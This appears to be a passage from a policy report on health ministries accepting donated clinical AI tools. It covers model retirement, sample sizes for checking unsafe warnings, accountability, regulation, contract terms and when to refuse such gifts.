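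Other models don't last any longer. OpenAI will shut down the original GPT-5, dated August 2025, on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. At that pace, a ministry would go through about six models during an eight-year handover, the length of Gavi's final phase. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 also changed, from GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 to GPT-6.1 Sol by November. A ministry that had begun testing GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to decide whether to start again.

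The replacement may well be better. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and filter out more unsafe advice, and they describe their own results as a benchmark for one moment. But CAD4TB shows that a model that is just as good overall can still go wrong when it is used with its predecessor's settings. Penda's instructions define when a warning is yellow and when it is red, and its engineers tuned them on older models, so a new model might apply them differently. If it gave twice as many red warnings, clinicians who already ignored many good ones might ignore more.

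OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests through both models and compare the answers before switching. This leaves the testing to the customer. The company has also scheduled its own platform for running such tests to shut down on 30 November 2026, and points users to another program.

A ministry that ran an open model would not be forced to retire it, but it would still have to check the model as patients and guidelines changed.

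### How many warnings must experts review?

The trial provides a baseline for checking a replacement. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's red warnings and judged 918 to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 40 to be neutral. They rated 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as clearly so, a combined 4.2%.

If a ministry switches models and wants to know whether that rate has doubled to 8.4%, a sample of 50 warnings would be far too small. The ministry would expect about two unsafe warnings at the old rate and four at the doubled rate, but the old model would produce four or more about one time in six by chance.

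Two choices determine how many warnings are enough. The usual 5% level means accepting a 5% risk of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. A power of 80% means that the check would catch a real doubling four times out of five. The number of warnings is then:

Warnings needed = (1.96 × √(old rate × (1 − old rate)) + 0.84 × √(new rate × (1 − new rate)))² ÷ (new rate − old rate)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Each square root measures how much a result varies by chance. For a doubling, the top of the fraction is (0.393 + 0.233)², or about 0.39, and the bottom is 0.042², or 0.00176, which gives about 220 warnings. Reviewers would expect 9 of these to be unsafe at the old rate and 18 at the doubled rate, and the ministry would raise the alarm at about 15.

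Detecting a smaller change takes a much larger sample, because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates. The costs below assume that two physicians each spend 10 minutes on a warning and earn $30 an hour. The time and the wage are guesses that a ministry should replace with its own figures.

| Rise to detect | New rate | Warnings to review | Physicians' time | Cost |
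|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 8.4% | 220 | 73 hours | $2,200 |
| By half | 6.3% | 810 | 270 hours | $8,100 |
| By a quarter | 5.25% | 3,060 | 1,020 hours | $30,600 |

These sums are small. The worked budget for 1,000 clinics includes $100,000 a year for monitoring, which would pay for about 12 checks that could each detect a 50% rise. Each check needs the same sample size whether the tool serves 16 clinics or 1,000, so checking is much cheaper per patient in a national programme than in a small one.

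The physicians' time is harder to find than the money. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues. The median consultation in their trial lasted 11 minutes, so even the smallest check in the table takes as long as 400 consultations. A company can hire reviewers from anywhere, as OpenAI did for the first Penda study by Korom and colleagues. A ministry would probably have to take physicians away from patients.

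The table is also optimistic because it uses 4.2% as the exact old rate, when 1,000 warnings are only enough to place that rate between about 3% and 5.5%. Allowing for this uncertainty, detecting a doubling takes about 320 warnings, and detecting a rise by half takes thousands. Warnings given to the same clinician also tend to be similar, so more of them are needed. The trial's planners enlarged their sample by half to allow for this kind of clustering among patients, and doing the same here would raise 320 to about 480.

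A single national sample can also miss a local failure. If the tool went wrong only in clinics that had adopted a new record form, good warnings from other clinics would dilute the bad ones. Checking each of 50 districts separately for a doubling would take 11,000 reviews and cost about $110,000 a round, slightly more than the whole monitoring budget.

### What a review of warnings would miss

A review of red warnings would miss any dangerous prescription that a new model marked green, and the rate of unsafe warnings might even improve. A ministry therefore needs to review some green visits as well. WHO's guide to X-ray software describes a similar safeguard, in which a person rereads every image the software marks abnormal and 10% of those it marks normal.

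A valid warning also does nothing if the clinician ignores it. In the trial, clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 red warnings fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. It found fault with clinicians' responses far more often than with the advice itself.

Clinicians can make a tool better or worse by how they filter its advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports that in 118 visits (8.0%), the advice fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes. But clinicians adopted harmful and beneficial suggestions at different rates, so a ministry cannot work out the effect on patients from the quality of the advice alone.

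The Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues showed that better-looking treatment plans do not always mean better care. A cheap check of the notes is good for finding dangerous sentences but is a poor way to tell whether patients are better off.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Several organisations had some control over Penda's assistant during the trial, and the published account lets readers trace who was responsible for what.

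| Who | What they controlled | What they answered for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model and its retirement date | Notice of retirement; it had no role in the trial |
| Penda Health and its software supplier, EasyClinic | The instructions, the warnings and the patient record | Running the tool |
| PATH, the trial's sponsor | The trial | Received reports of every serious event within 48 hours |
| Independent safety board | Advice to change, pause or end the trial | Patients' safety while the trial ran |
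| Clinicians | The final decision | Full responsibility for their patients |
| Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board | Approval of medical devices | Nothing, because it ruled the tool outside its scope |

After the trial, the sponsor and the safety board no longer have a role. Clinicians are still responsible for their patients, but each would struggle to notice drift because they see only a small share of the warnings. OpenAI controls the model but does not see what happens to patients. Penda is in the best position to run checks because it holds the records and can change the model's instructions.

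A ministry that took over a tool like this would, like Penda, have to pay for the checks and decide how to respond when one failed, for example by rewriting the instructions, switching models or turning the assistant off. If a separate company ran the software, the ministry might need that company's permission and staff to make any of these changes.

Making the clinician fully responsible keeps a person in charge of each decision, and clinicians who know they are responsible are more likely to question bad advice. This works less well for a health worker who uses the tool because nobody nearby has the skill to question it. Nievelstein and colleagues write that when AI contributes to a wrong diagnosis, it may be unclear whether the radiologist, the vendor or the institution is responsible. They want hospitals to settle this when they buy the tool.

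#### Regulators

The Kenyan board's decision meant that the trial needed no approval from a device regulator, although ethics committees and the Nairobi and Kiambu county authorities approved it. The board may have ruled this way because the tool advises a clinician and does not act on its own, but the published account does not give its reasons. If the same ruling applies to routine use, Kenya's device regulator would not review a change of model either.

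One decision in Kenya doesn't show what regulators elsewhere in Africa or in South Asia would do, because each decides for itself whether advisory software counts as a medical device. A donated assistant could therefore face a full review in one country and none in its neighbour. A regulator that did regulate such tools as medical devices would need staff who can evaluate a new model every year or so.

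WHO does some of the checking of tuberculosis software on behalf of countries. It first recommended such software in 2021, after reviewing three products. In June 2025 it approved six after independent testing, partly because the original three had released new versions, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO (2024) has also drafted a technical specification for makers who want it to prequalify their software. Failure to comply would lead to removal from its list.

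It makes sense for one agency to test a product for everyone, but four years passed between the two reviews, and a new version of CAD4TB comes out every year. WHO also sets no universal cut-off and leaves local calibration and monitoring to each programme. Its approval therefore shows that the product can work, but each ministry has to find out whether it is working in its own clinics.

### What richer health systems manage

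Hospitals in rich countries have more help with monitoring AI tools but have not solved the problem. The American College of Radiology runs a programme called Assess-AI, which Nievelstein and colleagues present as a model for monitoring tools after installation. They want monitoring to track whether a tool is running, how fast it responds and whether it works equally well for different groups of patients. A shared programme helps because many hospitals together reach a useful sample much sooner than any one of them could alone.

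Few radiology departments have appointed a clinical lead for AI with time set aside for the job, according to the same paper. Many institutions have no data engineers of their own and rely on the vendor for everything, including the evidence that the product works. The paper rests on its authors' experience and a selective reading of the literature, so it is weak evidence on how common these gaps are. But the problem is familiar, and it is more serious for a ministry that depends on a donor's engineers.

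Nievelstein and colleagues warn that AI also gives already scarce specialists more work, including checking for bias and monitoring performance. A hospital with 20 radiologists can assign one of them to this work for a day a week, but doing the same in a country with only 20 would take away a much larger share of its care.

### Would anyone know if patients had been harmed?

None of these studies documents a patient harmed by a donated tool that nobody was checking. Fehr et al. and Codlin et al. ran new software on old X-rays, so the errors they describe left nobody untreated. In the Kenyan trial, 27 patients went into hospital and six died, but an independent review attributed none of these events to the assistant.

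The trial's results are reassuring, but they cannot rule out rare harm. If researchers see no cases in a group of patients, the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of patients, a rate at which they would see no cases about 5% of the time. The trial followed 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the AI assistant, so harm could be as common as one patient in 1,560. At that rate, a national programme with 10 million annual consultations could harm up to 6,400 people a year. The real number may be zero, and the tool may prevent more harm than it causes, but the trial was too small to settle either point.

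An ordinary clinic would also be much less likely to find a case the software missed. Without the trial's follow-up calls, a man with tuberculosis whose X-ray scores 35, below the cut-off of 40, goes home without a sputum test. If he falls seriously ill six months later, another clinic may diagnose him, but its staff have no reason to ask which version of the software read his first X-ray.

Companies and regulators have long-established systems for collecting reports of side effects from medicines, including donated ones. An AI tool outside the regulator's scope may have no such system, so a nurse who suspects that one of its warnings is wrong may not know whom to tell. A ministry would then probably receive no reports, whether or not the tool was safe.

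In the Kenyan trial, an error in the patient record system's settings gave the AI assistant to some clinicians who were supposed to work without it, affecting 45 visits. The researchers found and corrected the error quickly because they were checking who had access.

The strongest objection to requiring checks is that patients may have nothing better. With version 7 and the wrong cut-off, the South African programme would still have found 66 of the 99 people with tuberculosis. A clinic without a radiologist could miss many more if it switched the software off until someone could monitor it. This objection holds for a tool known to find disease that staff would otherwise miss. It is much weaker for an assistant whose benefit to patients is unproven, because a clinic without it still has a clinician.

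## What terms should a health ministry ask for, and when should it refuse?

A health ministry has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the donor still needs clinics to adopt the tool and the ministry can walk away without losing anything. Unpaid bills, lost records and unchecked software are easier to prevent in the agreement than to fix afterwards.

Outsiders can rarely read these agreements. In February 2026 Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic that covers health, education and government software. Anthropic announced usage credits, training and technical support, but no later price, notice period or exit terms. *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government* (Sofi, 2026) describes the memorandum as non-binding and says it is unclear who would be responsible for the consequences if Anthropic retired the model or raised its price. Rwanda can also walk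 away, but leaving will get harder as officials design their work around one company's model. Anthropic also did not explain what will happen after its four-year partnership with the Gates Foundation ends. The contracts may contain protections that nobody has announced.

### A price after the free period

A ministry should ask for a maximum price for the years after the gift. Otherwise the supplier can charge more than the market price, by up to what it would cost the ministry to switch. A maximum is safer than a fixed price because AI gets cheaper, and a maximum lets the price fall. Kudymowa's *What does AI progress mean for health systems* cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, fell by more than 99% in two years. Because a maximum limits later price rises, the supplier may offer a shorter free period.

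Even the American government accepted nearly free AI without knowing what it would cost later. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to each federal agency for $1 for a year, MeriTalk reported. As that deal and similar ones neared their end on 30 September 2026, Google's terms required customers to renew at a price per user, OpenAI's subscriptions would not renew automatically, and Anthropic had published no renewal terms, according to FedScoop. The GSA, the agency that negotiates these deals, then announced a 27-month offer from OpenAI at a 50% discount, with agencies paying for what they use. The discount is good, but agencies learned of it only weeks before the old deal ended. A health ministry in a poor country is a much smaller customer and would probably get a worse offer.

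The agreements on X-ray software for tuberculosis are a better model. The Clinton Health Access Initiative published a three-year price of $7,500 per X-ray unit, which covers unlimited scans, training, updates and maintenance. The suppliers also agreed prices for using the software to look for other conditions, such as lung cancer. But access ends when the payments stop. The Stop TB Partnership has sold a rival product, InferRead, for $5,000 with a permanent licence and one year of support. A programme that expects to lose its budget might prefer a permanent licence, because it could keep reading X-rays without paying again.

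The Gates Foundation's *Global Access Statement* requires grantees to make the products it funds, including software, available to poor people in developing countries at an affordable price. The foundation may also ask for a pricing framework and a plan for keeping the product going after the project. According to Knowledge Ecology International's *Gates Foundation v. Teachscape*, it has gone to court against a contractor on a $70 million education project in a case that involved these terms. ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation’s health strategies, ‘global access agreements’ fail* gives a sceptical account of the rule's record on COVID-19 vaccines, even though CureVac, BioNTech and Moderna had all signed such agreements.

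A promise of "affordable" pricing doesn't set a specific price, and it may not apply to a company's existing model, which the foundation probably didn't fund. A ministry should therefore ask whether the promise covers the fee for the model as well as the software around it.

### A rising government share

If the ministry pays part of the cost from the first year, it learns what the tool costs and whether the finance ministry will support it. For a tool that costs $2 million a year, as in the budget for 1,000 equipped clinics, the government could pay 10% in the first year, 25% in the second and 50% in the third, a total of $1.7 million, before taking over the full cost. Without those steps, it would have to add the whole $2 million to a single year's budget.

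Gavi has for years asked countries to pay a rising share of vaccine costs, and the State Department releases money for Zipline's centres only after a government has agreed to pay. Neither arrangement guarantees payment, as Ghana's debt to Zipline shows. A co-payment can also exclude the poorest countries, which is why Gavi asks them to pay so little.

A ministry short of cash could contribute staff as its share of the costs. If it put the tool's trainers and help-desk workers on the public payroll from the start, it would avoid the problem Ugandan HIV clinics had when PEPFAR's counsellors and data clerks left. Mukherjee, Sarker and Khanduja (2026) recommend a costed plan for moving each tool into the public budget well before donor funding ends. They work for a consultancy that promotes small AI models for poorer countries, and they don't document a case where such a plan worked, but Kilkari's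 handover in India followed much the same approach.

### Notice, and what to do if the supplier fails

Governments usually set budgets once a year, so a ministry needs at least 12 months' notice before a donor or supplier withdraws. OpenAI's standard promise is six months' notice, and it gave three for GPT-4o, the model in the Kenyan trial. To give 12 months, a company would have to keep an old model running for longer, which takes computing power it could use for newer ones.

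The White House budget director, Vought (2025), told US federal agencies in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* to make sure that the parts needed to run and monitor an AI system stay available for as long as the agencies need them. This was an instruction to buyers, so it doesn't show that any company has agreed to the term. A health ministry could still copy the wording, which comes from the government of the country where most of the donors are based.

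A notice period offers little protection if the supplier goes bankrupt. Rwanda had a ten-year agreement with Babyl but got about a month's warning that the service would end. For a service that patients rely on, the ministry also needs the right to run the software itself or hand it to another company, as BBC Media Action arranged when it bought transferable licences for Kilkari. That right is useful only if the ministry has the code and engineers who understand it.

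### Records that the ministry can take with it

The agreement should entitle the ministry to its patient records, including the notes the AI tool produced, in a standard format whenever it asks. After Babyl closed, nurses could not use what its doctors had written about their patients. Providing the records this way takes some extra engineering time. The ministry should test the export every year to check that it works.

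The ministry should also set clear limits on what the supplier may do with the records. Vought told agencies that their contracts must permanently bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. Suppliers may collect and keep data only when the work reasonably requires it. According to JD Supra, the same rules recommend that agencies ask for data and models they can move elsewhere and arrange to transfer knowledge and data as soon as they decide not to extend a contract. An African ministry can reasonably ask an American company for the same protection.

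This term may make some gifts smaller, because a company may be donating partly to get access to the data. Mukherjee and colleagues advise governments to settle who owns the data before a pilot begins, since a developer may otherwise end up controlling a dataset that nobody had thought about.

### The right to change the model

A ministry that can replace the model is protected if its price rises or it is retired. Tuberculosis programmes can already do something like this. The Global Fund's *List of eligible X-rays systems and CAD/AI software for TB Screening* (2025) shows which software works on each X-ray machine. One portable machine from the American maker MinXray works with three competing products, so a programme can change the software and keep the machine.

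The ministry would have to pay to test a clinical assistant. Under the assumptions used earlier, physicians could check whether unsafe warnings had doubled at a cost of about $2,200, but engineers would also have to adjust the tool's instructions. The right to switch models is also hard to use if the whole gift is in usage credits, because the ministry would have to pay cash for any other company's model. A partnership that includes both grants and credits could set aside some of the grant money to try a rival model in a few districts.

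### Money for checks, and someone who can stop the tool

A donor could pay for monitoring for two years after the free period, when a new government budget is least likely to cover it. At the $100,000 a year assumed earlier for 1,000 clinics, that would cost about $200,000, or 0.4% of Horizon 1000's $50 million. A university or regulator should hold the money, because a ministry under pressure might spend it on medicines and a supplier should not pay the people who check its product. EVAH, the $60 million research fund, is probably the nearest existing example, but it pays for studies, not routine checks.

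Checks only help if someone can act on them. The agreement should name an official who can switch the tool off in one clinic or in all of them without the donor's permission, and set the result that triggers a decision. In the example with 220 reviewed warnings, the trigger might be 15 unsafe ones. A false alarm would take a useful tool away from patients, so the official also needs a quick way to retest the tool and turn it back on.

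There are precedents outside routine care for pausing or stopping a project. The Kenyan trial had an independent safety board that could advise pausing it, and Uganda's health ministry stopped unapproved digital projects in 2012. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that regulators grant approvals that expire and depend on continued monitoring. That would give the regulator a reason to review the tool again, but Kenya's device regulator ruled that Penda's assistant was outside its scope.

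### An end date with a review

A gift without a clear end encourages officials to assume that someone will renew it. Uganda's HIV officials, for example, expected PEPFAR to come back.

The ministry should review the tool a year before the donation ends, while it can still put the tool in the next budget or plan its removal. If the ministry makes no decision, the tool should stop. Under OpenAI's $1 offer, for example, subscriptions did not renew automatically. A tool that patients depend on might need a short extension, but someone should have to approve it.

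The ministry will also need a comparison group. If it introduces the assistant in a randomly chosen half of the districts in the first year, it can see by the review whether patients there did better than patients in the other half. The other districts would have to wait a year, which matters more if the tool is already known to help patients.

### The case for accepting quickly

In Rwanda in July 2026, Bill Gates made the strongest case for adopting AI quickly, warning that its late arrival would widen the gap with rich countries. According to allAfrica, he said that Africa has the world's most overloaded health workforce and that tools to help it make decisions "will save many, many lives". *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (Pollard, 2026) quotes a later post in which he wrote that AI will be either "the greatest equalizer" or the "worst source of injustice".

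The shortage of health workers is urgent, and aid is shrinking. In 2025, 26 of the 34 wealthiest countries cut their development aid (Pollard, 2026, *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI*). Gates wrote in his annual letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), that deaths of children under five rose that year from 4.6 million to 4.8 million, the first rise this century, and blamed the fall in support from rich countries. Modelling commissioned by his foundation suggests that a lasting 20% cut in health aid could lead to 12.5 million more child deaths by 2045. The foundation campaigns for aid, but even a much lower figure would be terrible.

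Countries that start early may also have more say in how the tools develop. The Gates Foundation has formed a group of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to improve AI in languages that current tools handle badly. A ministry whose nurses already use an assistant can report the mistakes it makes in their language while developers are working on that language.

If the best estimate from the Kenyan trial is right, an assistant in 1,000 clinics prevents 50,000 treatment failures a year, so delaying the rollout by six months to negotiate would mean 25,000 more failures. A ministry can reduce that harm by introducing the tool in some clinics under a short agreement while it negotiates the terms for a national rollout.

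### The reply

Getting a service early helps only if it survives. Babyl closed with more than six years left on its agreement. When American funding ended, clinics in Malawi lost electronic records and clinics in the Western Cape lost HIV patients. These failures show that the end of funding needs as much planning as the launch, though they don't prove that patients would have been better off without the services.

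An early tool can also be unsuitable for the hospitals that adopt it. Mukherjee and colleagues describe IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and was trained on data from an American hospital. Hospitals in India, Thailand and South Korea adopted it, but its recommendations did not suit local care and the project collapsed.

Even the Gates Foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, told Bishop that AI cannot make up for government cuts. Bill Gates made a similar point about his own money in 2025, telling reporters, according to Medical Brief, "I am not capable of making up what the government cuts". Aid cuts therefore give a ministry reason to want help of any kind, but only a weak reason to accept donated AI without conditions.

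Kudymowa, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, doubts that AI will close the shortage of health workers over the next two to five years, because it cannot provide hands-on care. She adds that it may only move a bottleneck, for example when screening finds more patients than clinics can treat. Her conclusions rest on a quick review of recent writing, but the point about screening doesn't depend on that review, because every positive X-ray needs a laboratory test, so more positives mean more tests.

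### Three good years, or never having the tool

Suppose a ministry accepts a free assistant in 1,000 equipped clinics, and the donor withdraws it after three years. Would patients have been better off if the ministry had refused it?

The comparison below counts benefits and costs in treatment failures. The benefit is the best estimate from the Kenyan trial. The other figures are assumptions, because nobody has measured skill loss, staff time or exit costs for a donated assistant in a poor country. Money is converted to treatment failures by assuming that every $40 the health system spends elsewhere prevents one.

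| Item | Assumption | Effect over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 50,000 fewer failures a year for three years | 150,000 fewer |
| Staff time | 3,000 health workers lose five days a year, at $20 a day | 22,500 more |
| Exit cost | $600,000 to retrain staff, move records and restore old routines | 15,000 more |
| Skill loss | 10,000 extra failures a year for two years after the tool goes | 20,000 more |
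| Total | | 92,500 fewer |

On these assumptions, three good years are much better than none, so it would be a mistake for a ministry to refuse the gift because it will end. The next table changes one assumption at a time until the advantage disappears.

| Assumption | Starting value | Value at which the gift stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | 50,000 fewer failures | About 19,000 fewer |
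| Skill loss | 10,000 extra failures a year for two years | About 56,000 a year for two years, or 10,000 a year for 11 years |
| Staff time | 5 days a year per worker | About 26 days |
| Exit cost | $600,000 | $4.3 million |
| What other health spending achieves | One failure prevented per $40 | One per $11.50 |

The benefit is the assumption most likely to reverse the answer. At this scale, the trial's results are compatible with anything from 130,000 fewer failures a year to 10,000 more, and 19,000 fewer is well inside that range. The exit cost alone would reverse the answer only if it were seven times higher. Skill loss could also reverse it if the loss were as large, relative to the benefit, as in the Polish colonoscopy study and lasted more than about three years, but the Norwegian trial found no significant loss.

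Smaller errors can also add up. If the benefit were half as large and the skill loss twice as large, the ministry would end up with 2,500 more failures than if it had never had the tool.

Vaccination and basic medicines may do far more good per dollar than an AI assistant. If so, a few days of a nurse's time or $600,000 in exit costs is a bigger sacrifice than it looks, because the ministry could have used that time or money for those services instead.

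Tuberculosis software is a much easier case in a place without radiologists. Nobody there can lose the skill of reading X-rays, and evidence shows that the software finds people with the disease. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 people screened have tuberculosis, and the software flags 87 of them. If one machine screened everyone in a year, a $2,500 fee would come to about $29 for each of the 87, before the cost of X-rays and laboratory tests. When the donation ends, the clinic is roughly where it started, and the people it found have been treated.

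### When to refuse

A ministry should not refuse a gift just because it will end or because the donor won't promise a later price, provided clinics can return cheaply to their old way of working. These limits matter more when the tool requires a clinic to give up something that already works, such as its paper registers or rule-based reminders. In that case the ministry should insist on keeping the old system usable, and refuse the tool if that isn't possible.

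Unacceptable data terms are a stronger reason to refuse than a high fee, because a ministry can drop a tool or renegotiate a fee later but cannot recover patient records that a company has already copied or used to train a model. It should refuse even a tool that clearly works on these grounds, unless patients would die without it and no other supplier exists.

A clinical assistant with no proven benefit to patients should have to meet a higher standard than X-ray software in a refugee camp. The ministry should decline a national rollout if nobody has the authority or time to check its advice. It should also decline if most clinics lack computers and electronic records and the donor won't pay for them, since the yearly cost would then be closer to $6.7 million than $2 million. A trial in ten or twenty clinics would be enough to learn how much staff time the tool takes, and the ministry could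 still decline to expand it.

A ministry can send MSF's 19 questions to a donor before responding to its offer. Refusing a large funder is still awkward when the same organisation pays for vaccines or malaria drugs. In the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026), Suzman wrote that lasting progress depends on supporting governments as they define their own priorities. A minister who turns down an AI assistant because the country needs nurses or laboratory supplies more can quote that line to the foundation and ask whether it would fund those instead.
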